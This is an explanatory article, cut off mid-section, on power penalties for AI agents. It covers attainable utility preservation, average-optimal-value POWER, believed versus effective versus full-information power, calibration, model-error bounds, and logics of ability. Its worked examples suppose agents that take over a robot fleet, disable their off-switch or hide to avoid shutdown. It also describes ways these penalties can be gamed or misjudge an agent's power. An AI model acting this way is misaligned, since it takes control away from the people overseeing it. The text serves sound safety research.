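# Subjective and objective power in penalties on an AI agent's power

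## What a power penalty is and what it measures

A power penalty is a term in an AI agent's reward that lowers the reward when the agent becomes more able to achieve goals in general. Here, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue an objective, such as a warehouse robot, a share-trading program, or a language model that runs commands on a computer. The designers set the agent a task, estimate how much each possible action would add to its general ability to achieve goals, and subtract a proportional amount from the reward for that action. The agent can still do the task, but plans that gather control along the way score worse than plans that don't.

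Estimating "general ability" is the difficult part, and the estimate depends on whose information it uses. A designer can target the power the agent believes it has, the power it would exercise by acting on those beliefs, or the power it would have if it knew everything about its situation. All three use the same few formulas from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error.

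### Why anyone would penalize power

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they want. A robot with a slightly wrong goal may only drive to the wrong shelf, and then someone corrects it. But money, computing power and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so researchers call them instrumentally convergent. An agent with a wrong goal therefore has a reason to seek them and to keep people from correcting it.

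Alexander Turner, who worked out much of the mathematics below, made the sharper claim in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that unaligned goals "tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies" because gaining power helps an agent reach those goals. An optimal policy is the way of acting that collects the most reward. A goal is unaligned if acting optimally on it is not what people want, and a catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want, whatever that is.

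Two claims support the conjecture. People who still control the future can usually make something good of it, and an agent normally has a reason to take that control from them only if it can use it for its own goal. The words "tend to" allow for exceptions, which Turner lists. An unaligned agent whose best course is to do nothing would be harmless. An agent that values hurting people for its own sake would be catastrophic even if it didn't seek power, and an AI that mismanages a power grid might accidentally set off a nuclear war. But if the conjecture usually holds, designers could prevent most of the harm by penalizing gains in power, without first describing human values.

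Philosophers dispute how far AI agents would seek power by default. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading arguments, including theorems by Turner and co-authors, do not show that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that agents would seek power by default, but warns that it may be of little use in predicting an agent's behaviour unless the agent could gain near-absolute power.

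### Rewards, beliefs and values

Reinforcement learning breaks an agent's activity into steps. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, and the agent takes an action *a* and receives a number called the reward. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), usually a little below 1, once for every step of delay. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a prize of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. A γ close to 1 makes the agent patient, while at γ = 0 it cares only about the next reward.

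Many agents also carry a world model, an internal prediction of what follows from each action. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this as optional, since some agents find good actions by trial and error alone. An agent that cannot see the whole state needs a belief state, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states of the world given what it has observed. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot thinks a closed room is equally likely to be empty or occupied, and then hears a noise that is twice as likely to come from an occupied room as from an empty one. Its probability that the room is empty should fall to one third. In principle the belief state holds everything from the past that the agent needs to choose well, but Murphy notes that computing it exactly is hopeless for most problems, so real agents approximate it.

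Value functions put these pieces together. V∗(*s*) is the expected discounted reward from state *s* onwards if the agent acts optimally. Q∗(*s*, *a*) is the same quantity when the first action is fixed as *a* and the agent acts optimally afterwards:

Q∗(*s*, *a*) = expected reward now + γ × expected V∗ of the next state

V∗(*s*) is then the largest Q∗(*s*, *a*) over all available actions. Each goal has its own V and Q. Turner calls their values attainable utility, which is the expected reward an agent could collect for a goal if it pursued that goal from now on.

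### The attainable utility preservation penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty out of this quantity and called the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer supplies the task reward R and also a set of auxiliary goals. These are other reward functions, numbered 1 to *n*, which never pay the agent anything and serve only to measure its general ability. Turner and his co-authors generated theirs at random. The agent then maximizes

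AUP reward(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = |Q₁(*s*, *a*) − Q₁(*s*, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(*s*, *a*) − Qₙ(*s*, ∅)|

Scale(*s*) = Q₁(*s*, ∅) + … + Qₙ(*s*, ∅)

For each auxiliary goal, the penalty takes the absolute difference between the attainable utility after the action and the attainable utility after doing nothing (∅). Dividing the total by the scale expresses it as a fraction of what the agent could achieve anyway, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't affect the penalty. λ (lambda) sets the weight of the whole penalty, and a designer who trusts the task reward less should set it higher.

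As an illustration, take a warehouse robot that earns 1 for delivering a box. It can wait, deliver the box alone, or first take over the other robots in the building and deliver with their help. Its attainable utilities for three auxiliary goals might look like this:

| Auxiliary goal | Wait | Deliver alone | Take over the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack crates | 40 | 39 | 60 |
| Sort parcels | 30 | 30 | 55 |
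| Stay switched on | 30 | 30 | 45 |

The scale is 100, the sum of the "wait" column. Delivering without taking over the fleet changes one entry by 1, so with λ = 0.67, the default in *Conservative Agency*, the robot scores 1 − 0.67 × 1/100, or about 0.99. Taking over the fleet changes the entries by 20, 25 and 15, a total of 60, so the robot scores 1 − 0.67 × 60/100, or about 0.60. The takeover would be the better plan only if it raised the task reward from 1 to more than about 1.40.

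That threshold moves with λ, and Turner came to see this as a weakness. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Turner predicted that competing firms would keep allowing their systems a little more impact until someone went too far.

A power penalty compares an action with an inaction baseline, which is the outcome of doing nothing. If the baseline is the world as it stood at the start, the penalty also counts changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted at all, the agent can gain by undoing its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that is carrying it to destruction. As long as the vase survives, the world differs from the one where the robot never acted, so the robot can collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase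 back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues therefore use a stepwise version, which compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the agent's current state. Each effect then counts once, and doing nothing is never penalized. This version also has a flaw, which Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised with Turner, who had no clean fix. In an example from work by Victoria Krakovna and co-authors, a robot opens a door on its way out, and wind will now blow in and smash a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the stepwise version treats closing the door as a change and penalizes the robot for closing it.

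The penalty can also understate an action's effects when they arrive late. Suppose the only auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, and people will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at once has an attainable utility of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing for one step has an attainable utility of 249, because Q is calculated as if the agent pursues the goal from the next step on, and so disables the switch then. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250. *Conservative Agency* addresses this by having the agent simulate several further steps of inaction with a world model and compare the attainable utilities at the end.

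Dropping the sign penalizes an agent for losing ability as well as for gaining it. An earlier method by Krakovna and co-authors penalized only losses, and Turner and colleagues object that such a penalty would let an agent avoid correction. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, hiding somewhere in the factory raises every attainable utility, so a penalty on losses does not apply. But penalizing losses can also discourage an agent from finishing its task. When reaching the goal ends the robot's run, all its auxiliary utilities drop to zero, the penalty equals the scale, and a task reward of 1 shrinks to 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67 that leaves 0.33, and above λ = 1 the robot never finishes the task.

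Turner later proposed penalizing only increases in power, reasoning that if the conjecture is right, the damage comes from gains in power. The robot could then finish its job without penalty but would still be penalized for hiding from shutdown. Strictly, only this later form is a power penalty, because the original also penalizes decreases.

### Power as average optimal value

AUP gives the change that an action makes. It does not say how much power an agent has in a given state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, supply that by treating power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Draw a reward function at random, compute how well an optimal agent starting in state *s* could do on it, and average over many draws. The result, average optimal value, has two defects. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which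 it has no control, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The finished definition subtracts the one and rescales the other:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions of [V∗(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever and collects the same reward R at every step, so V∗ = R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and the rescaling turns this back into R, so the agent's POWER is the average of R, which is 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, it picks the state with the higher reward. The higher of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so that is the agent's POWER. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4. Each additional option increases POWER by less than the one before.

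POWER and the AUP penalty are calculated from the same values but can give different results for the same action. If an action raises one attainable utility by 10 and lowers another by 10, the average doesn't change, but the AUP penalty is 20.

The definition makes a strong assumption by using V∗, the value an agent would get if it saw the full state of the world and planned perfectly. The theorems hold only for optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks are only partly observable and that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal.

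### Whose estimate?

Every term in these formulas except the task reward and λ is an estimate of what the agent could do. In the *Conservative Agency* experiments, set in tiny grid worlds, the agent learned its own auxiliary Q-values over 6,000 practice episodes, and the versions that planned ahead had perfect models of their surroundings. Few agents outside a test will have these advantages. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends AUP to partly observed environments by using the agent's beliefs. This is probably the natural approach, but beliefs can be false. A robot that is sure of the wrong code for a locked door will count everything behind the door as within its reach, while one that has the right code but doubts it will count too little. The formulas don't specify which estimate the penalty should use when what the agent thinks it can do differs from what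 it can do.

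## Believed, effective and full-information power

Attainable utility depends on a plan and on the world in which the agent carries it out. A robot with the wrong door code, for example, plans with a mistaken model of the world and then acts in the real one. An agent's believed power is how well its plan does in its model, its effective power is how well that plan does in reality, and its full-information power is how well the best possible plan would do in reality.

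### The definitions

Start with a single goal *g* and a policy, or plan, π. Write V(π, *g*) for the expected discounted reward that π collects for *g* in the real world, and V̂(π, *g*) for the reward the agent expects from π, given its belief state and its world model. If the agent pursued *g*, it would choose the plan with the highest V̂. Call that plan π̂. Then

Believed power for *g* = V̂(π̂, *g*), the highest V̂ of any plan

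Effective power for *g* = V(π̂, *g*)

Full-information power for *g* = the highest V(π, *g*) of any plan

In the last line, "any plan" includes plans that rely on facts the agent can't observe, such as "type 37" when the code is 37. Full information covers the present state of the world and how it works, but not chance events that haven't happened yet. If a lock drew its code at random after the agent had typed, even a fully informed agent could only guess.

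Repeating the calculation for each auxiliary goal and averaging the results gives a measure of power in general, not just for one goal. The agent chooses a new plan for each goal.

Believed power also takes account of what the agent expects to find out along the way. Zhang and Zhang (2011), in *Speeding Up the Convergence of Value Iteration*, give the standard equation for an agent that cannot see the whole state. If *b* is its belief state, then

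V̂(*b*) = max over actions *a* of [expected reward now + γ × sum over observations *o* of P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × V̂(*b*′)]

where *b*′ is the belief the agent would hold after taking action *a* and observing *o*. An agent that knows it can read a note before trying a door already counts the benefit of reading it.

These three names are working labels. "Subjective power" usually means believed power, but people use "objective power" for both effective and full-information power, which can differ widely. POWER, the rescaled average of optimal values, is a full-information measure. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that it sometimes gives odd results. For example, some policy would pick the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They propose scoring the policy the agent would actually choose for each goal, which measures effective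 power.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, make a similar distinction in a measure of human power that they want AI systems to increase. They separate the estimate that guides a person's choices from the probability that the person reaches the goal, and count only that probability towards the person's power. The robot calculates both, however, so the probability is the one given by the robot's world model.

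### A keypad with 100 codes

A keypad guards a room. One of 100 codes, from 00 to 99, opens the door. All are equally likely, and the keypad allows one try. With the door open, the agent's attainable utility averaged over its auxiliary goals is 1. With the door closed it is 0.2, because the agent can still do some things without the room. Assume that an open door makes no goal harder and that a failed try costs nothing. Then the agent does best to type the code it finds most probable, whatever its goal. If it gives that code probability *p*, its believed power is

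*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8*p*

An agent with no clue has *p* = 0.01 and believed power 0.208. Here are four agents in front of the same door:

| What the agent believes | Believed power | Effective power | Full-information power |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the code | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every code has a 1% chance | 0.208 | 0.208 on average | 1 |
| A wrong code has a 90% chance | 0.92 | 0.2 | 1 |
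| The right code has a 10% chance, every other code less | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |

Full-information power is 1 in every row because typing the right code is always physically possible. The clueless agent's effective power is 1 if its guess is right and 0.2 if it is wrong, and 0.208 is the average over many doors.

The last agent gives the right code a probability of only 10%, but it still opens the door. It spreads the other 90% evenly over 99 codes, so each gets less than 1%, and it types the right code because that code seems most likely to it. Its low confidence reduces its believed power but doesn't change its effective power.

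That depends on the try being free. Suppose instead that a wrong code sets off an alarm and leaves the agent with 0. The doubtful agent now expects 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 from trying and 0.2 from leaving the keypad alone, so it doesn't try. Both its believed power and its effective power are then 0.2. Beliefs affect effective power only by changing what the agent does, and the effect of its confidence on that choice depends on the stakes.

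### What holds for any beliefs

Effective power never exceeds full-information power, however good or bad the agent's beliefs are. For each goal *g*, full-information power is the highest real value of any plan, and π̂ is one of those plans, so V(π̂, *g*) can't be higher. The same is therefore true of the average over goals.

Hauskrecht (2011), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses the same intuition, that one "cannot get a better solution with less information", to put an upper limit on the value an agent can expect when it sees only part of the state. Finding the best plan for such an agent is extremely hard, and for tasks with no fixed end no algorithm can do it in general. The problem is much easier if the agent sees the whole state, so Hauskrecht solves that version and averages its values over the agent's belief state to get the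 limit.

Given a correct model of the world, full-information power can therefore take much less computation to calculate than believed power, even though it describes an agent that doesn't exist. In Hauskrecht's test problem, a robot with unreliable movement and wall sensors had to find a target in a maze of 20 rooms. It had only six actions and eight possible observations, but the exact methods of the time couldn't solve the problem.

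### Calibrated beliefs

We can't place believed power in this ordering without knowing something about the quality of the agent's beliefs. The useful condition is calibration. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) defines an agent as calibrated if, for every belief it can hold, each state occurs as often as the belief predicts across all the situations in which the agent holds that belief.

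Calibration is different from knowledge. In Simeone's example, a forecaster who ignores all the evidence and always quotes the overall frequencies is perfectly calibrated. The clueless agent at the keypad is such a forecaster, and the agent that knows the code is also calibrated.

A single case can't settle whether an agent is calibrated. An agent that is 90% sure of a code and is wrong may still be perfectly calibrated, if such codes work nine times out of ten. Over ten such doors, its effective power averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, the same as its believed power. The third and fourth agents in the table are miscalibrated only if their errors recur, so that the "90%" codes usually fail or the "10%" codes usually work.

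**Believed power equals average effective power.** Simeone proves this for an agent that acts once, and the argument goes as follows. Take all the situations in which the agent holds the same belief *q*, which gives each state *s* the probability *q*(*s*). The agent chooses the same plan in all of them, because its belief is all it has to go on. Calibration means that state *s* really does occur in a fraction *q*(*s*) of these situations. So the plan's average result is

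sum over *s* of *q*(*s*) × (value of π̂ in state *s*)

and the agent worked out exactly this sum to get its believed power. The two are equal within each group, and hence overall. They are also equal after averaging over goals. To cover longer tasks, treat the choice of a whole plan as the single act, and treat everything the agent doesn't know, including how the world will respond, as part of the state.

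*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) calls the corresponding guarantee for yes-or-no predictions "no surprises", meaning that a decision-maker's average loss equals the loss it expected. The guarantee covers only the average. The clueless agent at the keypad, for example, expects 0.208 but always gets either 0.2 or 1.

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves a converse, that predictions must be calibrated if treating them as correct is the best way to use them in every possible decision. A miscalibrated agent therefore loses something in at least one decision, but a given set of auxiliary goals may not contain that decision. The doubtful agent loses nothing at the ordinary keypad but loses 0.8 when the alarm is fitted. I expect any short list of goals to miss some of these losses, which can make a badly calibrated agent look as capable as a fully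 informed one.

Believed power can also be at most the average full-information power. To see why, fix a belief *q* and pick any plan. In each state, the best plan for that state does at least as well as the plan you picked, so averaging over states gives

max over plans of [sum over *s* of *q*(*s*) × value in *s*] ≤ sum over *s* of [*q*(*s*) × best value in *s*]

The left side is believed power, and the right side is the full-information power the agent expects. If the agent is calibrated, this expectation is correct on average.

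This is a case of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards, the average of the values at several points is at least the value at the average point. Believed power is convex because the value of any one plan is a straight-line function of the agent's probabilities, and believed power is the highest of these lines at each point. At the keypad, believed power is 1 in each of the 100 states of certainty and 0.208 in total ignorance, which is the average of those states. A similar inequality holds for empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses.

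Decision theorists call the gap, 1 − 0.208 = 0.792, the value of perfect information. It is the most attainable utility that the agent should give up to learn the code before it types. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) proves that, in a one-step decision, the expected value of a perfect observation is never negative and has an upper limit. At the keypad the limit is 0.8, the difference in attainable utility between an open and a closed door, and for an agent that knows nothing about the code, the information is worth 0.008 less than that.

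Partial information closes part of the gap. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (Laouar, Ho and Sunberg, 2026) defines the value of information as the difference between what an agent can expect if it uses its observations and what it can expect if it plans without them, and traces the idea to Ronald Howard's work in 1966. Suppose a note beside the keypad gives the first digit of the code, leaving ten possible codes. An agent that reads the note can expect 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, while one that ignores it can expect 0.208, so the value of the note is 0.072. The agent that reads it has the same believed power as the doubtful agent in the table, but its average effective power is also 0.28, because its 10% estimate is accurate.

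### Wrong beliefs

Without calibration, believed power can be above or below effective power. The agent that is sure of a wrong code overestimates its power by 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72, and the doubtful agent underestimates its power by 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

Believed power can exceed full-information power. If somebody has cut the keypad's wiring, so that no code works, full-information power falls to 0.2. An agent that doesn't know about the wiring and is 90% sure of a code still has believed power 0.92. Jensen's inequality still holds under the agent's beliefs, because it wrongly expects that a fully informed agent would reach 1.

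An agent can also overestimate its power without any systematic bias. Suppose it has two plans, each worth 0.5, and it independently estimates each at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But the agent picks the plan that looks better, and the higher estimate is 0.6 unless both are 0.4, which happens a quarter of the time. Its believed power therefore averages 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55, although neither plan is worth more than 0.5. A calibrated agent would allow for the noise and expect 0.5. Simeone describes the related problem of estimating an action's value from a limited sample. Even for an action chosen in advance, the estimate is too high about half the time, and picking the best-looking of many actions makes overestimation worse.

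### The simulation lemma

The more wrong the agent's model is, the further apart the three quantities can be. In a one-step decision, the error in a plan's value is at most the probability that the model puts in the wrong place, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. Both mistaken agents at the keypad misplace 0.9 of the probability for the code they type, and the outcomes differ by 0.8, so the error can be at most 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each agent's error is exactly 0.72.

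The simulation lemma extends this to many steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. Let ε_R be the largest error in the model's predicted rewards. Let ε_T be the largest error in its predictions of the next state, which they measure by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all states. A model that misplaces 1% of the probability has ε_T = 0.02, because the 1% is missing from one place and surplus in another. For every policy, the difference between its value in the model and its value in reality is then at most

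ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Applying the lemma to π̂ bounds the gap between believed and effective power. The same bound holds for the gap between believed and full-information power, because if no plan's value is off by more than some amount, neither is the highest value.

1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. It is squared in the second term because the model can be wrong at every step, and each mistake can affect all later rewards. An error in one step's reward doesn't affect later rewards, so reward errors matter much less. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at every step changes a value by at most 1, out of a maximum of 100.

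With the same γ, if a model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step but has no error in the rewards, the lemma gives an error bound of 0.99 × 0.02/(2 × 0.0001) = 99. Since values can only lie between 0 and 100, this bound rules out almost nothing.

Lobel and Parr found that the lemma overstates the damage, because its proof adds another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. In fact each step can only misplace 1% of whatever was still in the right place. After *t* steps, at least 0.99^*t* of the probability is still correct, which is 37% after 100 steps. Keeping track of this, they get the limit

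1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

which is 49.7 in the example. A model that is 99% right at each step can still misjudge an agent's power by half of the maximum. The table gives the limits for the same 1% error at three discount factors:

| γ | Highest possible value | Original limit | Lobel and Parr's limit | Lobel and Parr's limit as a share of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
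| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | 91% |

No general limit can be lower than theirs, because they construct a case that reaches it. The case has two states that the agent can never leave, one with a reward of 1 at every step and the other with a reward of 0. The agent's model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of falling from the first into the second. If the second state represents shutdown, the agent expects a 1% risk of permanent shutdown at each step when there is none. At γ = 0.99, its believed power is 50.3 and its effective power is 100. If the model and reality are swapped, the agent expects no risk of shutdown, and its believed power is 100 while its effective power is 50.3. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so averaging over goals won't remove this kind of error.

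These are worst cases, and errors in a real model may partly cancel. But a better proof wouldn't remove the dependence on the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that improvement has to come from training the model differently.

The gap between full-information and effective power can be up to twice as large, because the agent can both underrate the best plan and overrate the one it chooses. Both happen in the keypad example if the agent that is 90% sure of a wrong code spreads the other 10% evenly over the remaining codes. It then gives the right code a probability of about 0.1% and values typing it at 0.201. It underrates the right code by 1 − 0.201 = 0.799 and overrates the wrong one by 0.92 − 0.2 = 0.72. The agent loses 0.8, which is the sum of these two errors, 1.519, minus the 0.92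 − 0.201 = 0.719 by which it valued the wrong code above the right one.

An agent can keep its error from growing with the horizon by not simulating the steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two ways of choosing between actions whose reward, between 0 and 1, arrives after *H* steps. If the agent simulates the steps, with an error of ε per step, the error in the value can reach *H* × ε, up to a maximum of 1, plus any error in judging the final outcome. If it predicts the final reward directly, the only error is in that one prediction. The auxiliary Q-values in *Conservative Agency* are direct predictions. But a direct prediction can be inaccurate, and an agent that has never pursued a goal has little to base the prediction on.

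Agents that do simulate have the same difficulty with unfamiliar goals. The lemma assumes a limit on the model's error in every state, but agents learn their models from experience, and a model is usually most accurate where the agent has already been. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this situation, with an added term for how far the policy under evaluation departs from the policy that collected the data. An agent's own task may need only familiar actions, but measuring its power means evaluating the best plan for each of many goals it has never pursued. Some of those plans will lead to states where its model is mostly guesswork, so its estimate of its own power may be much less reliable than its performance on the task would suggest.

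## Ability and control relative to what an agent knows

Philosophers and logicians argued about whose information counts long before anyone proposed a power penalty. In one of their standard cases, you are free to turn the dial of a safe however you like, but you don't know the combination. You can open the safe in the sense that some series of turns would open it and nothing stops you from making them, but you can't in the sense that you would almost certainly fail if you tried.

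The two senses resemble full-information power and effective power, and logicians have precisely defined ability along these lines. Their definitions cover one goal at a time and give a yes-or-no answer. Information theorists have a graded measure of control called empowerment, which doesn't involve goals and has separate versions for agents that know more or less about their situation.

### Knowing what to do

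Goldman (1972), in *Toward a theory of social power*, complained that nobody had a framework for putting questions about power precisely, which made it hard to find out, for example, how far a "power elite" dominates a country. A natural test of power is whether you would get a result if you wanted it, but a framework must also specify what else changes along with the wish. Suppose you don't know the combination to a safe. If your beliefs stay as they are, you would dial the wrong numbers. If you also receive whatever beliefs you need, you would open the safe, but so would almost anyone, and the test would no longer distinguish the owner from a stranger.

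Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*, understands power as ableness, which is what people can do in their actual circumstances. On this view, a person with no money may have the ability to eat caviar without being able to do so tonight. Whether you are able to open the safe then depends on whether your ignorance counts as one of your circumstances.

When the computer scientist Robert Moore wrote *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), nearly all planning programs assumed that the agent knew everything relevant. Moore wanted a theory for agents that don't. In Moore's example, you have a working telephone and know that to call Smith you must dial Smith's number, but you don't know whether that means dialling 221-1111, 221-1112 or something else. So you don't know what to do, although you could describe it correctly. Moore's thesis is that the knowledge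 an action requires is the knowledge of which action to take.

To make this exact, Moore describes what an agent knows by a set of possible worlds, the states of affairs compatible with everything it knows. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in all of these worlds. Now compare two sentences about the keypad from the previous section, where one of 100 codes opens a door:

- The agent knows that there is a code that opens the door.
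- There is a code that the agent knows opens the door.

The first sentence is true if every world the agent considers possible contains a working code, which may be 12 in one world and 85 in another. The second is true only if the same code works in all of them. Only an agent that satisfies the second sentence can open the door, in the sense that takes knowledge into account. "The right code" refers to different codes in different worlds, so the agent cannot yet follow the instruction "type the right code", though it can follow "type 37".

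Knowledge in this theory has to be true. Moore points out that believing an action will work isn't enough to achieve a goal, because the action must actually work. So an agent that is sure of a wrong code can't open the door. In Moore's logic, an agent that knows something knows that it knows it, but an agent that doesn't know something may not realize this, usually because it believes something false. An agent can therefore recognize the abilities it has, but it may also think it has abilities it lacks.

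The theory also covers agents that find things out along the way. You can plan to call Smith without knowing the number if you know how to look it up. Moore treats a complex plan as a description of a series of actions, and requires the agent to know at each point which action the description picks out. An agent can therefore use an instruction such as "if the light is red, type 12, otherwise type 85" only if it can tell whether the light is red. In Moore's example, you can use litmus paper to learn whether a liquid is acid only if you know the paper was in the liquid, see its colour and know how the colour depends on acidity. Similarly, reading "37" on a slip of paper beside the keypad helps only an agent that knows the slip is about this door.

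Moore assumes that agents draw every logical consequence of what they know, a large simplification that Moore compares to ignoring friction in physics. Under this assumption, an agent that knows the code is the twelfth prime number also knows that the code is 37. A real agent has to do the arithmetic, and if it held only an encrypted copy of the code, decrypting it might take longer than the age of the universe. The definition of believed power makes the same simplification by assuming that the agent finds the best plan its model allows.

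### Objective and subjective ability

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) extends this kind of reasoning to several agents acting at once. It can express statements such as "these agents can make sure the door eventually opens, whatever anyone else does". *Comparing variants of strategic ability* (Bulling and Jamroga, 2013) describes an ATL model as a list of the agents, the possible states, the actions available to each agent in each state, and the state that follows from every combination of actions. A strategy specifies what an agent does in each situation. A group can bring about an outcome if it has a strategy that does so on every path that might follow.

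In ATL, an agent or group is able to bring about an outcome if it can guarantee that outcome even in the worst case. Bulling and Jamroga give the example of two robots pushing a carriage around a circular track from opposite sides, with equal force. If both push or both wait, the carriage stays where it is. If only one pushes, the carriage moves in the direction that robot pushes. Neither robot alone can guarantee that the carriage moves, since the other might do the same as it does, or that it stays put, since the other might do the opposite. Together they can guarantee either outcome.

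The original version of ATL assumes that every agent sees the whole state. For agents that don't, a model also specifies which states each agent can't tell apart, and a strategy must prescribe the same action in all the states that look alike to the agent. This leaves two ways to define ability:

- An agent has objective ability if it has a strategy that succeeds from the actual state.
- An agent has subjective ability if it has a single strategy that succeeds from every state it can't tell apart from the actual one.

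Researchers use both definitions. In *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities*, Belardinelli, Condurache and colleagues (2022) developed a method that works for either one and used it to check whether anyone could coerce voters in the ThreeBallot voting system.

At the keypad, every agent has the objective ability to open the door. If the code is 37, the strategy "type 37" succeeds from the actual state, and even an agent with no clue could follow it. Subjective ability requires one code that works in every state the agent can't rule out. Here are the same four agents as before, if the agents that aren't certain still can't rule out any code:

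| What the agent believes | Objective ability | Subjective ability | Does the door open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Every code has a 1% chance | Yes | No | 1 time in 100 |
| A wrong code has a 90% chance | Yes | No | No |
| The right code has a 10% chance, every other code less | Yes | No | Yes |

Objective ability matches full-information power, which was 1 in every row. Subjective ability doesn't match anything in the earlier table. It is absent in the last three rows, although those agents differ widely in believed power and one of them always opens the door. This is because the logic represents which states an agent can't rule out, but not how likely the agent thinks they are.

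This makes subjective ability a poor guide to risk. If the keypad allowed 99 tries instead of one, an agent that didn't know the code would get in 99 times out of 100, yet it would lack the subjective ability to open the door until it was allowed a hundredth try. Objective ability overstates the risk, since by that standard every thief can open every combination lock. Someone checking a building's security would learn little from either measure without knowing how many guesses a thief gets.

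In the standard models, an agent with subjective ability also has objective ability. The actual state is always one of the states that the agent can't rule out, so a strategy that succeeds from all of them succeeds in reality. Believed power has no such guarantee, so subjective ability is not a yes-or-no version of it. For example, an agent that is certain of a wrong code has ruled out the actual state, which the standard models don't allow. If they did, this agent would have a strategy that works in every state it considers possible but fails in the real one. In the logical literature, "subjective" refers to an agent's real but limited knowledge, whereas in discussions of power penalties it usually refers to whatever the agent believes, true or false.

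Objective ability also differs from full-information power. Suppose a guard will set a new code this evening, out of the agent's sight, and the agent will reach the door tomorrow. An agent that could see everything would have a strategy certain to work, which is to type whatever code the guard sets. The real agent can't see the guard, so its strategy has to specify a code in advance, and the guard may choose a different one. So today it lacks even the objective ability to open the door. Tomorrow it will have that ability whatever the guard does, because some code will be correct and the agent could type it.

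So this agent can be sure of reaching a position from which it is objectively able to open the door, but it isn't objectively able to open the door now. This can't happen in the original version of ATL, where anyone who can reach a winning position can win. Bulling and Jamroga show that rules of this type can fail once agents lack information, and that different definitions of ability lead to different general laws. This matters in practice because most programs that check such models rely on these rules to work backwards from the goal one step at a time.

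Subjective ability also depends on memory. If the agent reads the code in the lobby and then walks to the door, it has the subjective ability to open the door only if its strategy can depend on what it saw earlier. In a notation due to Schobbens, logicians write I for agents that see the whole state and i for those that don't, and R for agents that remember the past and r for those that don't.

### Empowerment

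Empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, and the researchers think such answers reflect a general preference for keeping options open.

The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent puts an action *A* in at one end and receives a sensor reading *S* at the other. The amount of information that gets through is the mutual information

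I(*A*; *S*) = H(*S*) − H(*S* | *A*)

where H(*S*) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, and H(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent took. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The result depends on how often the agent takes each action, so empowerment is the highest value over all possible ways of choosing:

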